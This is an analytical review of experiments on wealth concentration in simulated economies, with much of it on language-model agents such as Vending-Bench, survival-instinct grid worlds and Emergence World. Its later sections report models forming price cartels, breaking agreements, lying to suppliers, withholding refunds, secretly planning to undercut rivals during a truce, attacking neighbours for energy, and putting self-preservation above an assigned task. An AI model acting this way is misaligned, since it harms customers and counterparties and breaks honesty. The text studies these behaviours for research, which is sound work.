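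Many agent economies forbid debt, so the poorer party's balance limits the size of a deal. This makes them more like the yard-sale model, and an experimenter who adds such a limit for convenience may raise the Gini considerably without changing the agents. A single run of the yard-sale model can also mislead. If half the identical agents are labelled "AI", their expected share of wealth stays at 50% because every exchange is fair. But one agent eventually owns everything, so the "AI" share in any run ends at either 0% or 100%.

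### Unequal returns

Real accounts earn different returns on their capital, and these differences tend to last. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) simulates 2,000 households over 600 periods as machines take over most of the work. All households follow the same spending rules, but each earns its own rate of return on its wealth. An above-average return takes about eight periods to lose half its advantage. A small fraction of households die each period and poorer newcomers replace them, which keeps the concentration of wealth from growing without limit.

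Wossnig then varied the spread of returns, measured as a standard deviation, and left everything else alone:

| Spread of returns | Final Gini coefficient | Share of the richest 1% | Share of the richest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.44 | 12% | 35% |
| 0.05 | 0.63 | 24% | 53% |
| 0.07 | 0.75 | 39% | 68% |

The economy starts with a Gini of about 0.6, so inequality fell at the smallest spread. The middle row uses the spread that studies of real households report. In a separate analysis of eight parameters under a wealth tax, the spread of returns accounted for more of the variation in the final Gini than any other parameter did.

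The simulation works the same way whether some households earn more because they are better investors or because they bought the right asset by accident. For an agent economy, the table means that a persistent gap of a few percentage points in trading skill can be enough to explain a high Gini. The Pokhara town's final Gini of 0.643 would be unremarkable here.

A wealth tax changed the Gini even more than the spread did. At a spread of 0.05, a 2% wealth tax cut the Gini from 0.63 to about 0.15, while an income tax combined with a universal basic income left it at 0.58. Wossnig treats the size of the wealth-tax effect as an upper bound, because the simulated state can take over shares without affecting their price. In Banzhaf's much simpler exchange model, too, even steep income taxes reduced inequality only slightly, and a large reduction required a wealth tax. A flat fee on profits in an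 agent market may therefore do little to limit the concentration of wealth.

### Using scripts as a control

Scripted agents give the experimenter exact control over every trait. One line of code can set everyone's talent to 0.6, or make half the agents retain 1% more than the task requires, without changing the rest of the program. Each run also takes little compute, so Pluchino and colleagues could do 10,000 of them.

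The drawback is that scripted agents have only the traits programmers give them. Running the original Sugarscape can't show whether language models take more than their task calls for, which requires observing language models, as researchers have done in a later version of Sugarscape. Scripted agents also adapt to one another only if their rules provide for it. A scripted shopper may keep buying from a seller that overcharges, where a language model might switch shops, haggle, or start overcharging its own customers. A bias that is profitable among scripted agents could therefore be unprofitable among language models, or spread from one model to another.

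Scripted simulations can measure how much concentration the market produces on its own. The experimenter keeps the market's code, starting balances, fees, random events and horizon, but replaces each language model with a script that does the assigned task and takes nothing more than the task requires. A few hundred runs with different seeds show the normal range of the Gini coefficient, the top share and the collective share. If the result with language models falls inside that range, acquisitive bias isn't needed to explain it.

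A result outside the range is still ambiguous, because language models may differ in skill more than the scripts do. One set of scripts should therefore copy the models' measured spread of skill. Even then, the comparison can't replace runs of the same language model with and without the bias, since scripts and language models differ in many other ways.

The same scripts can test the analysis. If the experimenter adds a 1% bias to half of them and the analysis does not detect it, a null result with language models is very weak evidence that the models are unbiased.

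Each testbed needs its own baseline, because even simulations that share a name can behave differently. Kehoe (2015), in *The Specification of Sugarscape*, found that the original rules don't specify when in the round an agent burns its sugar, or which agent gets a cell if two want it at the same moment. The original program avoided this conflict by moving agents one at a time, and simultaneous moves are known to give different results. Kremer-Herman and Gupta add that the original Sugarscape book leaves out the starting configurations of its experiments. They repeated three of the experiments on 20 further seeds. The seasonal migrations appeared every time, but the expected population swings were missing in four runs, and in two others a disease that should have died out or become endemic killed every agent.

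## Experiments that rerun the same world

A scripted baseline shows how much luck a market's rules can produce, but measuring how lucky a particular language-model agent was requires running the same world again. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, explain the idea with Harry Potter. Eight publishers rejected the first book before it sold millions of copies. A fan can say that the book was what readers wanted, and sales figures can't refute this because history happened only once. If someone could rerun the world several times from publication day, they could easily settle the argument. If the book succeeded every time, its qualities would explain its success, but if it flopped in every rerun, its original success was at least partly luck.

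In a simulated economy, the experimenter really can rewind. Several copies of the economy start from the same position and develop separately. Write *y*(*i*, *w*) for the final wealth of agent *i* in world *w*:

*y*(*i*, *w*) = *a*(*i*) + *e*(*i*, *w*)

Here *a*(*i*) is the agent's average over many worlds, and *e*(*i*, *w*) is its departure from that average in one of them. The spread of *e* measures luck. Everything that recurs across worlds contributes to *a*, including skill, acquisitive bias, and any advantage that the experimenter did not vary. An agent that starts beside the cheapest wholesaler in every world gets rich in every world, even though its starting position was luck. Rerunning therefore separates luck from skill and bias only if the experimenter reshuffles the starting positions. Even then, it does not separate skill from bias.

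### Music Lab

The classic experiment of this kind is Music Lab (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006, *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*), a website that offered 14,341 visitors free songs by 48 unknown bands. Visitors could listen to a song, rate it and then download it. The site assigned each visitor at random to one of nine worlds. In eight of them, visitors saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. In the ninth, the independent world, they saw no counts, so a song's share of the downloads there measures its appeal when visitors can't copy one another.

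Salganik and colleagues ran two experiments of this kind. The first showed the songs in a grid, in random order. The second showed them in a single list with the most downloaded song at the top, which made the download counts harder to ignore.

Their measure of luck is called unpredictability, *U*. It compares each song's share of downloads in every possible pair of worlds (28 pairs for eight worlds) and averages the differences over all pairs and all songs:

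*U* = average of |*pⱼ*(*i*) − *pₖ*(*i*)| over songs *i* and pairs of worlds *j*, *k*

*pⱼ*(*i*) is song *i*'s share of all downloads in world *j*. If every song had the same share in all eight worlds, *U* would be zero. But two groups of people never choose exactly alike, so *U* needs a baseline. The independent world had about 1,400 visitors, twice as many as each of the others. Salganik and colleagues randomly split these visitors in half, compared the halves, and repeated this 1,000 times.

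Visible counts made the songs' success more unequal and less predictable. In the first experiment, the Gini coefficient of the songs' shares was 0.24 in the independent world and ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 in the influence worlds. In the second, it was 0.19 in the independent world and ranged from 0.45 to 0.56 in the influence worlds. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any outcome was possible for the others.

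Salganik and Watts also calculated that, in the second experiment, knowing every song's appeal reduced the error in predicting a world's market shares by only 16%, compared with guessing that all the songs would do equally well. If wealth in an agent economy behaves similarly, an experimenter could know every agent's skill and still predict the outcome of a single run badly.

An experimenter can also introduce luck deliberately. In a follow-up experiment, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), false popularity figures weakened the link between a song's appeal and its popularity, and reduced total downloads. An agent-economy experiment could similarly give a randomly chosen agent an early windfall and measure how much of the advantage remains at the end.

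### The same market with language models

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated Music Lab with 13 language models in place of people. For each model they created 17 worlds: one independent world of 1,440 agents, eight worlds with weak influence and eight with strong influence. Each of the 16 influence worlds had 720 agents, and the experiment used 168,480 agents in total.

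A music generator supplied 48 new songs, which reduced the risk that the songs were in the models' training data. Each agent had a persona with an age, a country and favourite genres. It picked four titles, read the lyrics instead of listening to the songs, and decided which to recommend. The program then updated each song's recommendation count before the next agent's turn. Under weak influence, agents saw the counts beside titles in random order. Under strong influence, the most recommended songs also appeared at the top of the list.

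The mean Gini coefficient was 0.446 in the independent worlds, 0.706 under weak influence and 0.794 under strong influence. The winning songs also differed from world to world. Under strong influence *U* averaged 0.0239, compared with 0.0028 in the independent baseline. These figures look small because an average song's share is only 1/48, or 0.021. Multiplying *U* by 24, half the number of songs, gives the share of recommendations that would have to move to different songs to make one world match another. That share is 57% between strong-influence worlds and 7% between two halves of an independent world.

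Much of this difference comes from the first few agents. Hashemi and colleagues correlated each song's share among the first 30 agents in a world with its share among all later agents. For comparison, they correlated each song's share in the influence worlds with its appeal (its share in the independent world).

| Population | Appeal, weak influence | First 30, weak influence | Appeal, strong influence | First 30, strong influence |
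|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Music Lab) | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Five reasoning models (mean) | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Eight other models (mean) | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.93 |

The first 30 agents make up only 4% of a world, but their choices predicted a song's later success better than its appeal did in 12 of the 13 models under weak influence and in all 13 under strong influence. In the most extreme case, a small model, Gemma 3 4B, later success had a correlation of 0.998 with the first 30 agents' choices and 0.12 with appeal.

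Luck can have the same effect in an agent economy when agents can see who is already popular, for instance through sales rankings or customer reviews. A shop that happens to receive the first few orders may keep its lead for the whole run. An ablation that hides the rankings would show how much of the concentration depends on them.

More capable models were less affected. Hashemi and colleagues divided each model's *U* by its own independent baseline and compared the result with the model's score on a general capability index. The rank correlation was about −0.73 under strong influence and −0.72 under weak influence. Under strong influence, the reasoning models GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were slightly more predictable than people. Models with different scores also differ in size and training, so the correlation doesn't show that capability is the cause. Hashemi and colleagues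 expect susceptibility on simple tasks to keep falling as models improve, but think that harder tasks and rewards for conforming could raise it again. Experimenters should therefore measure luck separately for each model.

Longer runs may not remove early luck. In 15 of the 16 human influence worlds, the second half of the downloads matched the songs' appeal better than the first half. Among the language models, some worlds moved towards appeal and others away from it, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero. Lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, didn't help either. When Hashemi and colleagues lowered it from 1.0 to 0.7 in the eight non-reasoning models, *U* under strong influence went from 0.029 to 0.031.

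All these results concern the popularity of songs, not the wealth of agents. Songs don't make economic choices such as saving, overcharging or refusing a refund, and the agents that recommended them had no money at stake, so nothing in the experiment corresponds to acquisitive bias. The experiment is useful here as a method for measuring luck, and as evidence that copies of one model can turn a few early choices into a large and lasting difference.

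### A betting market with known skill

The agents in Qian's betting market did have wealth, and Qian set their skill in advance. All were copies of Claude Opus 4.8. Before any run, Qian put the predictions, the permitted margin of error for each and the rule for the final verdict in a public repository. This practice, called pre-registration, stops researchers from choosing their measure of success after seeing the results. That would be easy in an agent economy, because the Gini coefficient, the top share and the collective share can move in different directions.

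Each round begins with three hidden coin flips, which have eight possible results. Every agent receives a clue and divides its money among the eight results. All the bets go into one pool, and the agents that bet on the true result share the pool in proportion to what they staked on it. If an agent puts a fraction *b*(*x*) of its wealth on result *x*, and agents with equal wealth put an average of *B*(*x*) on it, the agent's wealth changes by a factor of *b*(*x*)/*B*(*x*) when *x* comes up. Any two agents face the same *B*(*x*), so it cancels when one growth rate is subtracted from the other:

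*Gₐ* − *G_b* = *Iₐ* − *I_b*

*G* is an agent's expected logarithmic growth per round. *I* is the information in its clue, meaning how far the clue moves the agent's probabilities from the starting odds. Knowing the result of a fair coin flip for certain is worth log 2, or about 0.693. The law holds exactly if the agents have correct probabilities and bet according to them.

Qian's largest measured deviation was 0.046, just inside the margin of 0.05. This supports the law less than it seems to, because the agents had equally informative clues in all four set-ups that tested it, so the law predicted differences close to zero. The largest difference in measured information between two agents was only 0.085. Qian also calculated both sides of the equation from the same stated probabilities, so the test mainly checks whether those probabilities are sensible.

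A live market with unequal clues tested the effect of information on wealth more directly. Three agents observed the same coin flip, one through a perfect sensor and the others through sensors that were wrong 10% and 25% of the time. Their clues carried 0.693, 0.368 and 0.131 nats of information, respectively. After 40 rounds, the agent with the perfect sensor held at least 99.9% of the money in all five runs. This is consistent with the law, which predicts that this agent's wealth relative to the second-best agent's grows by a factor of about 1.38 per round, or roughly 440,000 over 40 rounds.

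Skill, in the form of better information, explains this result, since the agents were copies of one model and Qian varied only their sensors. The identical outcome in all five runs would not be enough alone to rule out bias, because an agent with a strong bias might also win every time.

In a second live market, two of the three agents were clones that received identical clues. Qian predicted that the clones' final wealth would differ by no more than 10% in at least four of five runs. They finished with equal wealth in two runs, but the ratio was 3 to 1 in another and 5 to 3 in a fourth. The fifth run produced no result because in one round no agent had bet on the outcome that came up. Qian reports that the prediction failed.

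Qian's explanation is that the agents bet everything they had, so a clone that happened to bet differently from its twin in one round, and lost, was out of the market for good. But neither clone lost everything, so the effect seems to have been milder. As long as two clones place identical bets, their wealth rises and falls by the same factor. A single round in which their bets differ changes the ratio between them, and identical bets afterwards do not restore it. Larger bets make the initial gap larger. Qian suggests limiting each bet to part of an agent's wealth, or setting a minimum below which wealth cannot fall.

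An observer who saw only the 3-to-1 run might have concluded that the richer clone was shrewder or greedier. Experimenters can also use clones to measure luck in other economies by placing a few identical pairs in the market with equivalent starting positions. The gap within each pair shows how far chance alone can separate two agents.

Checks set in advance also caught a fault that could have been mistaken for a finding. In the first attempt at the live markets, the program could read only 36% of the agents' bets. It replaced the rest with bets split evenly across all eight results, and those replacements produced the differences in wealth. After Qian changed the instructions and allowed longer answers, the program could read every bet.

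Qian also gave one agent the result of a random coin flip and told another whether that coin matched a hidden one. Neither clue alone gives any information about the hidden coin, but together they reveal it. When a single copy of the model saw both clues, it recovered 0.62 of the possible 0.69 units of information. A group that shares its clues could therefore have an advantage that none of its members has alone, and tests of individual agents would miss it. Qian did not test whether separate agents would share their clues.

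### One set of conditions, two outcomes

Qian's other experiment studied how a population responds to incentives. Twenty agents repeatedly chose among positions numbered 0 to 15. Position 0 was the target and paid a bonus γ. A competing reward rose by *g* with each step away from the target, reached 12*g* at position 12 and then declined. Agents also earned a small payment for choosing the same position as their neighbours. Qian measured the population's misalignment as its average distance from position 0. The experiment combined three values of γ with three values of *g* and ran each of the nine combinations, or cells, eight times, for 72 runs in total.

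The theory under test predicted a smooth response, with the distance proportional to *g*/γ and to the spread of the agents' positions. In every run the agents bunched together too tightly for the theory to apply, so the experiment was inconclusive under the pre-registered rules. Qian instead observed a jump. When γ was greater than 12*g*, all 20 agents sat on the target in all 24 runs. When γ was smaller, 44 of the 48 runs ended within about three positions of the peak of the competing reward. Of the other four, one stopped partway, at an average distance of about 7, and three ended almost exactly on the target.

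Agents that read the payments and chose the best-paid position would produce the same jump, so the jump doesn't require special collective behaviour. The three runs that ended at the lower-paid target are harder to explain. In one cell, the target paid 6 and the peak paid 8.4. Seven of its eight runs ended at average distances of about 10 to 15 from the target, and the eighth ended at 0.25, almost exactly on it. Perhaps enough agents happened to gather there early, and the payment for staying with neighbours kept them there.

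Averages over this cell are misleading. When Qian raised the target's bonus from 6 to 6.5, the mean distance increased from 10.6 to 12.1 because the exceptional run moved from 0.25 to 12. The mean of the seven ordinary runs stayed at 12.1, so the increase doesn't show that a larger reward for good behaviour made behaviour worse. Lowering *g* by the same amount, from 0.7 to 0.2, brought all eight runs to exactly zero, because the peak then yielded only 2.4. Qian labels this comparison exploratory.

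The three runs that ended at the lower-paid target came from different cells but shared a seed, so they are not independent. Something the seed fixes, perhaps the agents' starting positions, apparently favoured the target. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), a study of opinions in groups of language models, similarly warns that those of its own cells that reuse a seed are not independent replications, because they share populations and networks.

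Qian changed what the positions paid but not the agents' dispositions, and all the runs were small-scale and used one model family. The jumps therefore don't show how a population would respond to a mild acquisitive bias. They are still a reason to test several doses of bias, since a bias might have no visible effect until it outweighs some competing motive, and then have a large one.

### The run as the unit of evidence

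Agents in the same run influence one another, so a thousand agents in one economy are not a thousand independent observations. Statisticians call the mistake of treating them as independent pseudoreplication. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) illustrates it with a network simulation that records a million data packets in one run, which gives the researcher a million observations of one experimental unit. The remedy is to reduce each run to one number, such as the AI agents' collective share, and then compare runs. Counted this way, Music Lab's 14,341 visitors amount to 16 influence worlds and two independent ones, and the 600 bets in Qian's market with unequal sensors amount to five observations.

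*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) tested whether copies of one model stay independent once they interact. Eight copies discussed a budget for 30 rounds and answered a short personality questionnaire before and after. Their answers shifted by about 0.18 points per trait more than those of copies that held no discussion. Copies that wrote a similar number of messages on their own shifted about three quarters as much, and the remaining difference could be due to chance, so it is unclear how much of the shift came from the conversation.

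Zheng and colleagues also estimate how much correlation between agents reduces the effective sample size, which is more useful for planning. Treating the eight agents as independent would overstate the effective sample size by a factor of up to 1.91, so eight agents could count as only about four independent ones. The problem gets worse in larger populations, and with the same correlation (0.129), 100 agents would count as about seven. However, the correlation varied between set-ups, and in some they found none. Agents in an economy are also linked through money, since one agent's spending is another's income.

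Even when each run is reduced to one number, the mean of those numbers can hide important differences between runs. Suppose that without a bias the AI share ends at 50% in every run, and that with the bias it ends at 50% in nine runs and 80% in the tenth. The mean rises by 3 points with a standard error of 3, so a standard test would find no significant effect. If all ten runs had ended at 53%, the mean would be the same, but the bias would have produced a small, dependable gain instead of an occasional large one. Δ is a difference between means, so it is the same in both cases. An experimenter should therefore publish the result of every run and, if one is far from the rest, do more runs to find out how often that happens.

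Language-model populations split this way in other settings too. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026), plausible claims spread through the whole population and implausible ones mostly did not, but a claim of intermediate plausibility could do either under identical conditions. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) found that two populations with the same members can hold opposite opinions, depending on which side influenced them earlier. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) ran a simulated web forum 30 times and treats the variation between runs as something to be described "rather than averaged away".

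Many experimenters can afford only a few language-model runs. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, deal with this by simulating a market of AI companies in two versions. They draw their statistical conclusions from many runs with scripted decisions, and use a smaller number of language-model runs mainly to examine the agents' reasoning. This division wouldn't be enough for studying acquisitive bias, because the effect of a language model's disposition has to be measured in runs where the model makes the decisions.

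The experimenter also has to know what each rerun repeats. A seed usually fixes the starting conditions and the order of moves but not the model's output, as *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (2026) notes of its simulated market. Two runs with the same seed, one with a bias and one without, can therefore diverge for reasons unrelated to the bias. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) used only two to six seeds for each pairing of pricing agents, and some runs diverged substantially. It therefore ranks the types of opponent but does not rely on the exact size of the differences between them.

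Repeating a single world many times has the opposite weakness, because it can't measure the luck of facing that particular world. *Business Arena* (2026), a marketplace benchmark, ran each model ten times in one shared world. Differences between models accounted for 64.8% of the variation in scores. The other 35.2% was variation among repeated runs of the same model, which reflects chance in how each run unfolded. A model that happened to suit that world would look skilled in all ten runs. To measure both kinds of luck, the experimenter needs to run each model several times in each of several worlds with different seeds.

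## Markets that compare different models

Even after many reruns of a world, an agent's average wealth still reflects both its skill and its bias. Experimenters usually look for differences in disposition by keeping the economy the same and changing the language model that runs the agents. Some let different models compete in one market, while others build identical economies and fill each with copies of a different model. Both methods have produced behaviour that looks acquisitive, including price-fixing and killing a neighbour for its energy.

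### A struggle for energy with no stated goal

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) replaces Sugarscape's scripted agents with language models and its sugar with energy. Moving uses 2 units of energy, standing still uses 1, and an energy source yields 50. Agents can also share energy, use 150 units to reproduce, or attack a neighbour, which kills it and transfers its energy to the attacker. The prompt contains these rules and a warning that an agent without energy dies, but no goal.

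The best-known figures come from a small test in which two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no energy source on the grid. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, but in only 16.7% when the prompt added that it was a player in a simulation game. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half the trials under either prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked in half the trials under the default prompt and in none under the game prompt, although Masumori and Ikegami's discussion describes the reverse, contradicting their own table. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave energy away in 83.3% of trials. Newer models have since replaced all eight.

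Masumori and Ikegami don't give the number of trials, but their results imply six. Every percentage in this test is a multiple of one sixth. GPT-4.1-mini shared energy 2.83 times on average under the game prompt, with a standard deviation of 6.94, which is exactly what one trial with 17 shares and five with none would produce. GPT-4o's rates are therefore 5 out of 6 and 1 out of 6. If the extra sentence made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur about 8% of the time, and GPT-4o's gap was the largest among eight models.

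The attacks are also hard to classify as acquisitive bias because the agents had no assigned task to define how much energy was enough. An agent with 20 units of energy can stand still for about 20 rounds, so an attack extended its life by roughly 20 rounds.

The agents' behavior once they had plenty of energy is more relevant. In simulations with up to 60 agents and two rich patches of energy, GPT-4.1-mini agents settled down when they had ample energy and could no longer reproduce. GPT-4o agents kept roaming, although moving used twice as much energy as staying put. Their roaming may reflect a tendency to acquire more energy or just a tendency to explore. Masumori and Ikegami mapped the agents' movements here but didn't compare their holdings, so the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

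Another test did set a task, to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps. GPT-4o always complied when the route was safe, but only 33.3% of the time when the route crossed lethal poison. Masumori and Ikegami interpret this as self-preservation overriding the task. However, the three models that always complied advanced only 6.7 steps on average through the poison, compared with 12.7 to 14 on the safe route, so most of them apparently died before reaching the treasure. GPT-4o may therefore have turned back out of good judgement as much as self-interest.

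### Vending machines and the instruction to maximise

Vending-Bench gives its agents an explicit goal. Petersson (2025) presented the original version in *Vending-Bench* as a test of whether models stay coherent over a long period and of their ability to acquire capital, which is skill in the sense used here. Petersson's company, Andon Labs, has since replaced that version with a harder one.

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs one vending machine for a simulated year. It finds wholesalers, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays $2 a day for the site. Some suppliers try to cheat it, others go out of business, and customers ask for refunds. In the prompt, the agent's primary goal is "to maximize profits and your bank account balance", and only the final balance counts.

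The leaderboard shows averages over five runs. GPT-6 Astra leads with $15,515, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 and Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937. Andon Labs gives a margin of $2,094 for Opus 5 and $1,181 for Opus 4.7, so the $245 difference between them could easily be noise. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000. Even the leader makes only a quarter of that, which leaves room for very large differences in skill. According to Andon Labs, the best models keep using their tools steadily all year and find products at good prices.

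A second version, Vending-Bench Arena, puts several agents at the same location. They can email one another, trade goods and send money, but Andon Labs scores each on its own balance. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) describes the goal as making more money than the other models. Agents could report one another to management, which sent the same automatic reply to every complaint and never intervened.

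Press accounts differ on the source of Opus 5's $11,182. TechRepublic attributes it to a competition, but Andon Labs' leaderboard lists it as the single-player average. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, matches the leaderboard and reports separate balances for the July 2026 Arena round: about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. Opus 5 therefore earned more than Sol when each ran a machine alone, and slightly less when they competed.

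Across all the July games, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi one. When all three agents were buying drinks at $1.50, Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. After the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch article that Reece (2026) quotes. TechFeed reports that Opus 5 dropped one agreement with Kimi and didn't mention it for a week. Opus 5 also offered a truce in a price war while planning, in its private reasoning, to keep undercutting its rivals on the most profitable products. Without being told to, it became a wholesaler and offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

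The 11 broken agreements are evidence of bad faith between agents, but they may have reduced the agents' collective share. When an agent undercuts a price floor, it takes sales from other agents, and customers pay less. If customers are the outside party, a cartel that every member honours takes more from them than one that falls apart.

Withholding refunds, by contrast, lets AI agents keep money that should have gone back to customers. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds across six Arena games, while Sol paid $655 and still won. If the two received similar complaints, ignoring them saved Opus 5 about $108 per game, or 1.5% of its final balance. This is the kind of slight bias the summing claim is about, and comparing the balances could not have revealed it.

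### Good conduct and low earnings

Two months earlier, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) had reported that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less often than earlier Claude models, and showed none of the deception or power-seeking seen in them. Opus 4.8 also earned much less than the previous Opus and Sonnet models. These results don't establish that honesty reduced its earnings, or that competition will therefore favour less honest models.

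Most of the reported failures look like incompetence, though:

- Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run.
- It accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated.
- It often left its machine mostly empty.
- It rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run and accumulated a dozen overlapping notes, some with nearly identical names.

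Andon Labs then ran the same model at a lower reasoning setting, and it did much better, though still worse than Opus 4.7. The suggested explanation is that long reasoning filled the model's working memory, so it had to condense its history more than twice as often and lost more of it. A technical setting can therefore change earnings substantially even when the model and its goal stay the same.

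*Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that the next Claude model, Claude Fable 5, was the only model to initiate price-fixing in five Arena games, and that it finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. In other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 10% of the time even if the two models were equally likely to form cartels.

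Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude. Andon Labs therefore adjusted for the number of emails, and Fable 5's rate of emails about coordination was still more than double that of Opus 4.8.

More recent results make a simple link between misconduct and profit even less plausible. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) gave each model six solo runs, then put all three together in four Arena games. The table also includes two models from earlier tests.

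| Model | Average solo balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected collusion about thirty times, but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |

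Astra, the model that never lied, earned the most. It finished $1,087 ahead of GPT-6 Sol, but subtracting computing fees cuts that lead to $381, because a simulated year costs $810 in fees with Astra and $104 with Sol. Anyone designing an experiment on acquisition has to decide whether to charge agents for the computing power they use.

The three September models did not collude. Their Arena balances averaged $10,530 for GPT-6 Sol, $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7. Together that is about $26,600, compared with about $17,600 for the three July models. Honouring or breaking cartels might explain some of the difference, but so might the September models being newer and more skilful.

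Andon Labs' rule for counting lies is more useful than the balances. Models often misremember prices, so a false statement counts as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's working memory at the time, or if its reasoning shows that it invented the number. In one case, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that these were its previous distributor's prices. The rule roughly separates forgetting from intentional deception. It may undercount lies by forgetful models, because a model that no longer has the true price in memory can present a guess as fact without meeting the first condition.

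Newer models don't always do better on this benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth in November, and 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) says it ordered in small quantities, bargained weakly and suspected it was in a test. Andon Labs has also begun to score models on real businesses in *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

### Bidding for jobs

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) describes a simulated gig platform called AI-Work, where eight language models and two scripted agents competed over 100 rounds. The platform listed 16 jobs per round, and each agent could win up to three. An agent could either bid for jobs or give up the round to train a skill. The platform chose winners by reputation and price, with some randomness, and a public leaderboard showed each agent's earnings. The results are averages over ten runs.

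GPT-OSS-120B had the largest market share, 15.0%, followed by GPT-5 with 14.2%. Llama 4 Maverick came last with 3.7%. The scripted agents, Specialist and Greedy, had 7.1% and 5.2%.

Unlike the Pokhara town, this market includes agents run by scripts instead of language models. Language models ran eight of the ten agents and earned about 87% of the income, 7 percentage points more than they would have under an equal split. The Gini coefficient of the ten average incomes is only about 0.19. The models could have earned the extra income without an acquisitive bias, because the scripts always bid a fixed fraction of the budget and couldn't adapt to their competitors.

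The winner's strategy shows how difficult it is to recognise acquisitiveness from outcomes. GPT-OSS-120B charged less than any other agent, winning jobs at an average of 55% of the posted budget. The Greedy script bid for the best-paid jobs at 80% of the budget and earned less than half as much. GPT-OSS-120B may have bid low because this was a shrewd way to make money or because it was disposed to take as many jobs as possible, and its market share is compatible with both explanations.

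A separate experiment by Chiu and colleagues kept the underlying model fixed and changed its prompt. Agents prompted to think about their own abilities, their rivals and their long-term plans won 1.5 times the market share of agents with standard prompts. Among the eight language models, first-placed GPT-OSS-120B won 1.56 times the share of seventh-placed Kimi K2, so better prompting can produce a gap almost as large as the one between these two models.

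The market's rules also had large effects, so how grasping or patient a model looked could depend on them. In simulations with 100 agents that acted at random, the Gini coefficient was 0.70 with one type of job and 0.24 with 64. The platform tracks reputation separately for each type, so a single agent is less able to win everything when there are more types. Among language models, publishing the previous round's winning prices led to persistent underbidding and less training, while payment by quality led to more training.

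### Identical worlds with different inhabitants

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) compares societies that are meant to differ only in the model used. It ran five worlds of ten agents for 15 days each. Four worlds each used a single model, and the fifth mixed all four. Each agent had a role, such as scientist, conflict mediator or resource strategist. The rules prohibited theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, so, unlike Vending-Bench, the experiment placed a limit on acquisition.

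Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration "several times" but don't say how many. They report one representative run per world and say the numbers varied between runs while the broad outcome stayed the same.

| World | Agents alive after 15 days | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | No crimes; 332 votes on 58 proposals |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Crimes rose steadily throughout |
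| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Violence and arson; everyone was dead within four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Few crimes, no votes and little coordination |
| Mixed | 3 | Crimes rose quickly, then levelled off |

The GPT-5-mini world shows why models are hard to compare. Its agents committed few crimes, but they also failed to organise themselves and died. Their low crime rate could reflect restraint or a general failure to act. In the Gemini world, all ten agents survived despite frequent crime.

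The crime figures don't measure acquisitiveness either, because they combine theft with punches and arson and leave out hoarding. The paper's Gini coefficients cover only survivors, so the two worlds that died out have none. The Gini can't exceed 0.67 with three survivors but can reach 0.9 with ten, so the mixed world is hard to compare with the others. Akkil and colleagues warn that one agent's wealth can shift the coefficient considerably.

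Their method for detecting deception is better suited to economic experiments. A language model flags suspicious statements, and the researchers check them against the world's records. For example, if an agent tells others that it has no credits left, the researchers can check the ledger. This could expose an agent that lies about its balance to keep its credits, even if that balance is ordinary.

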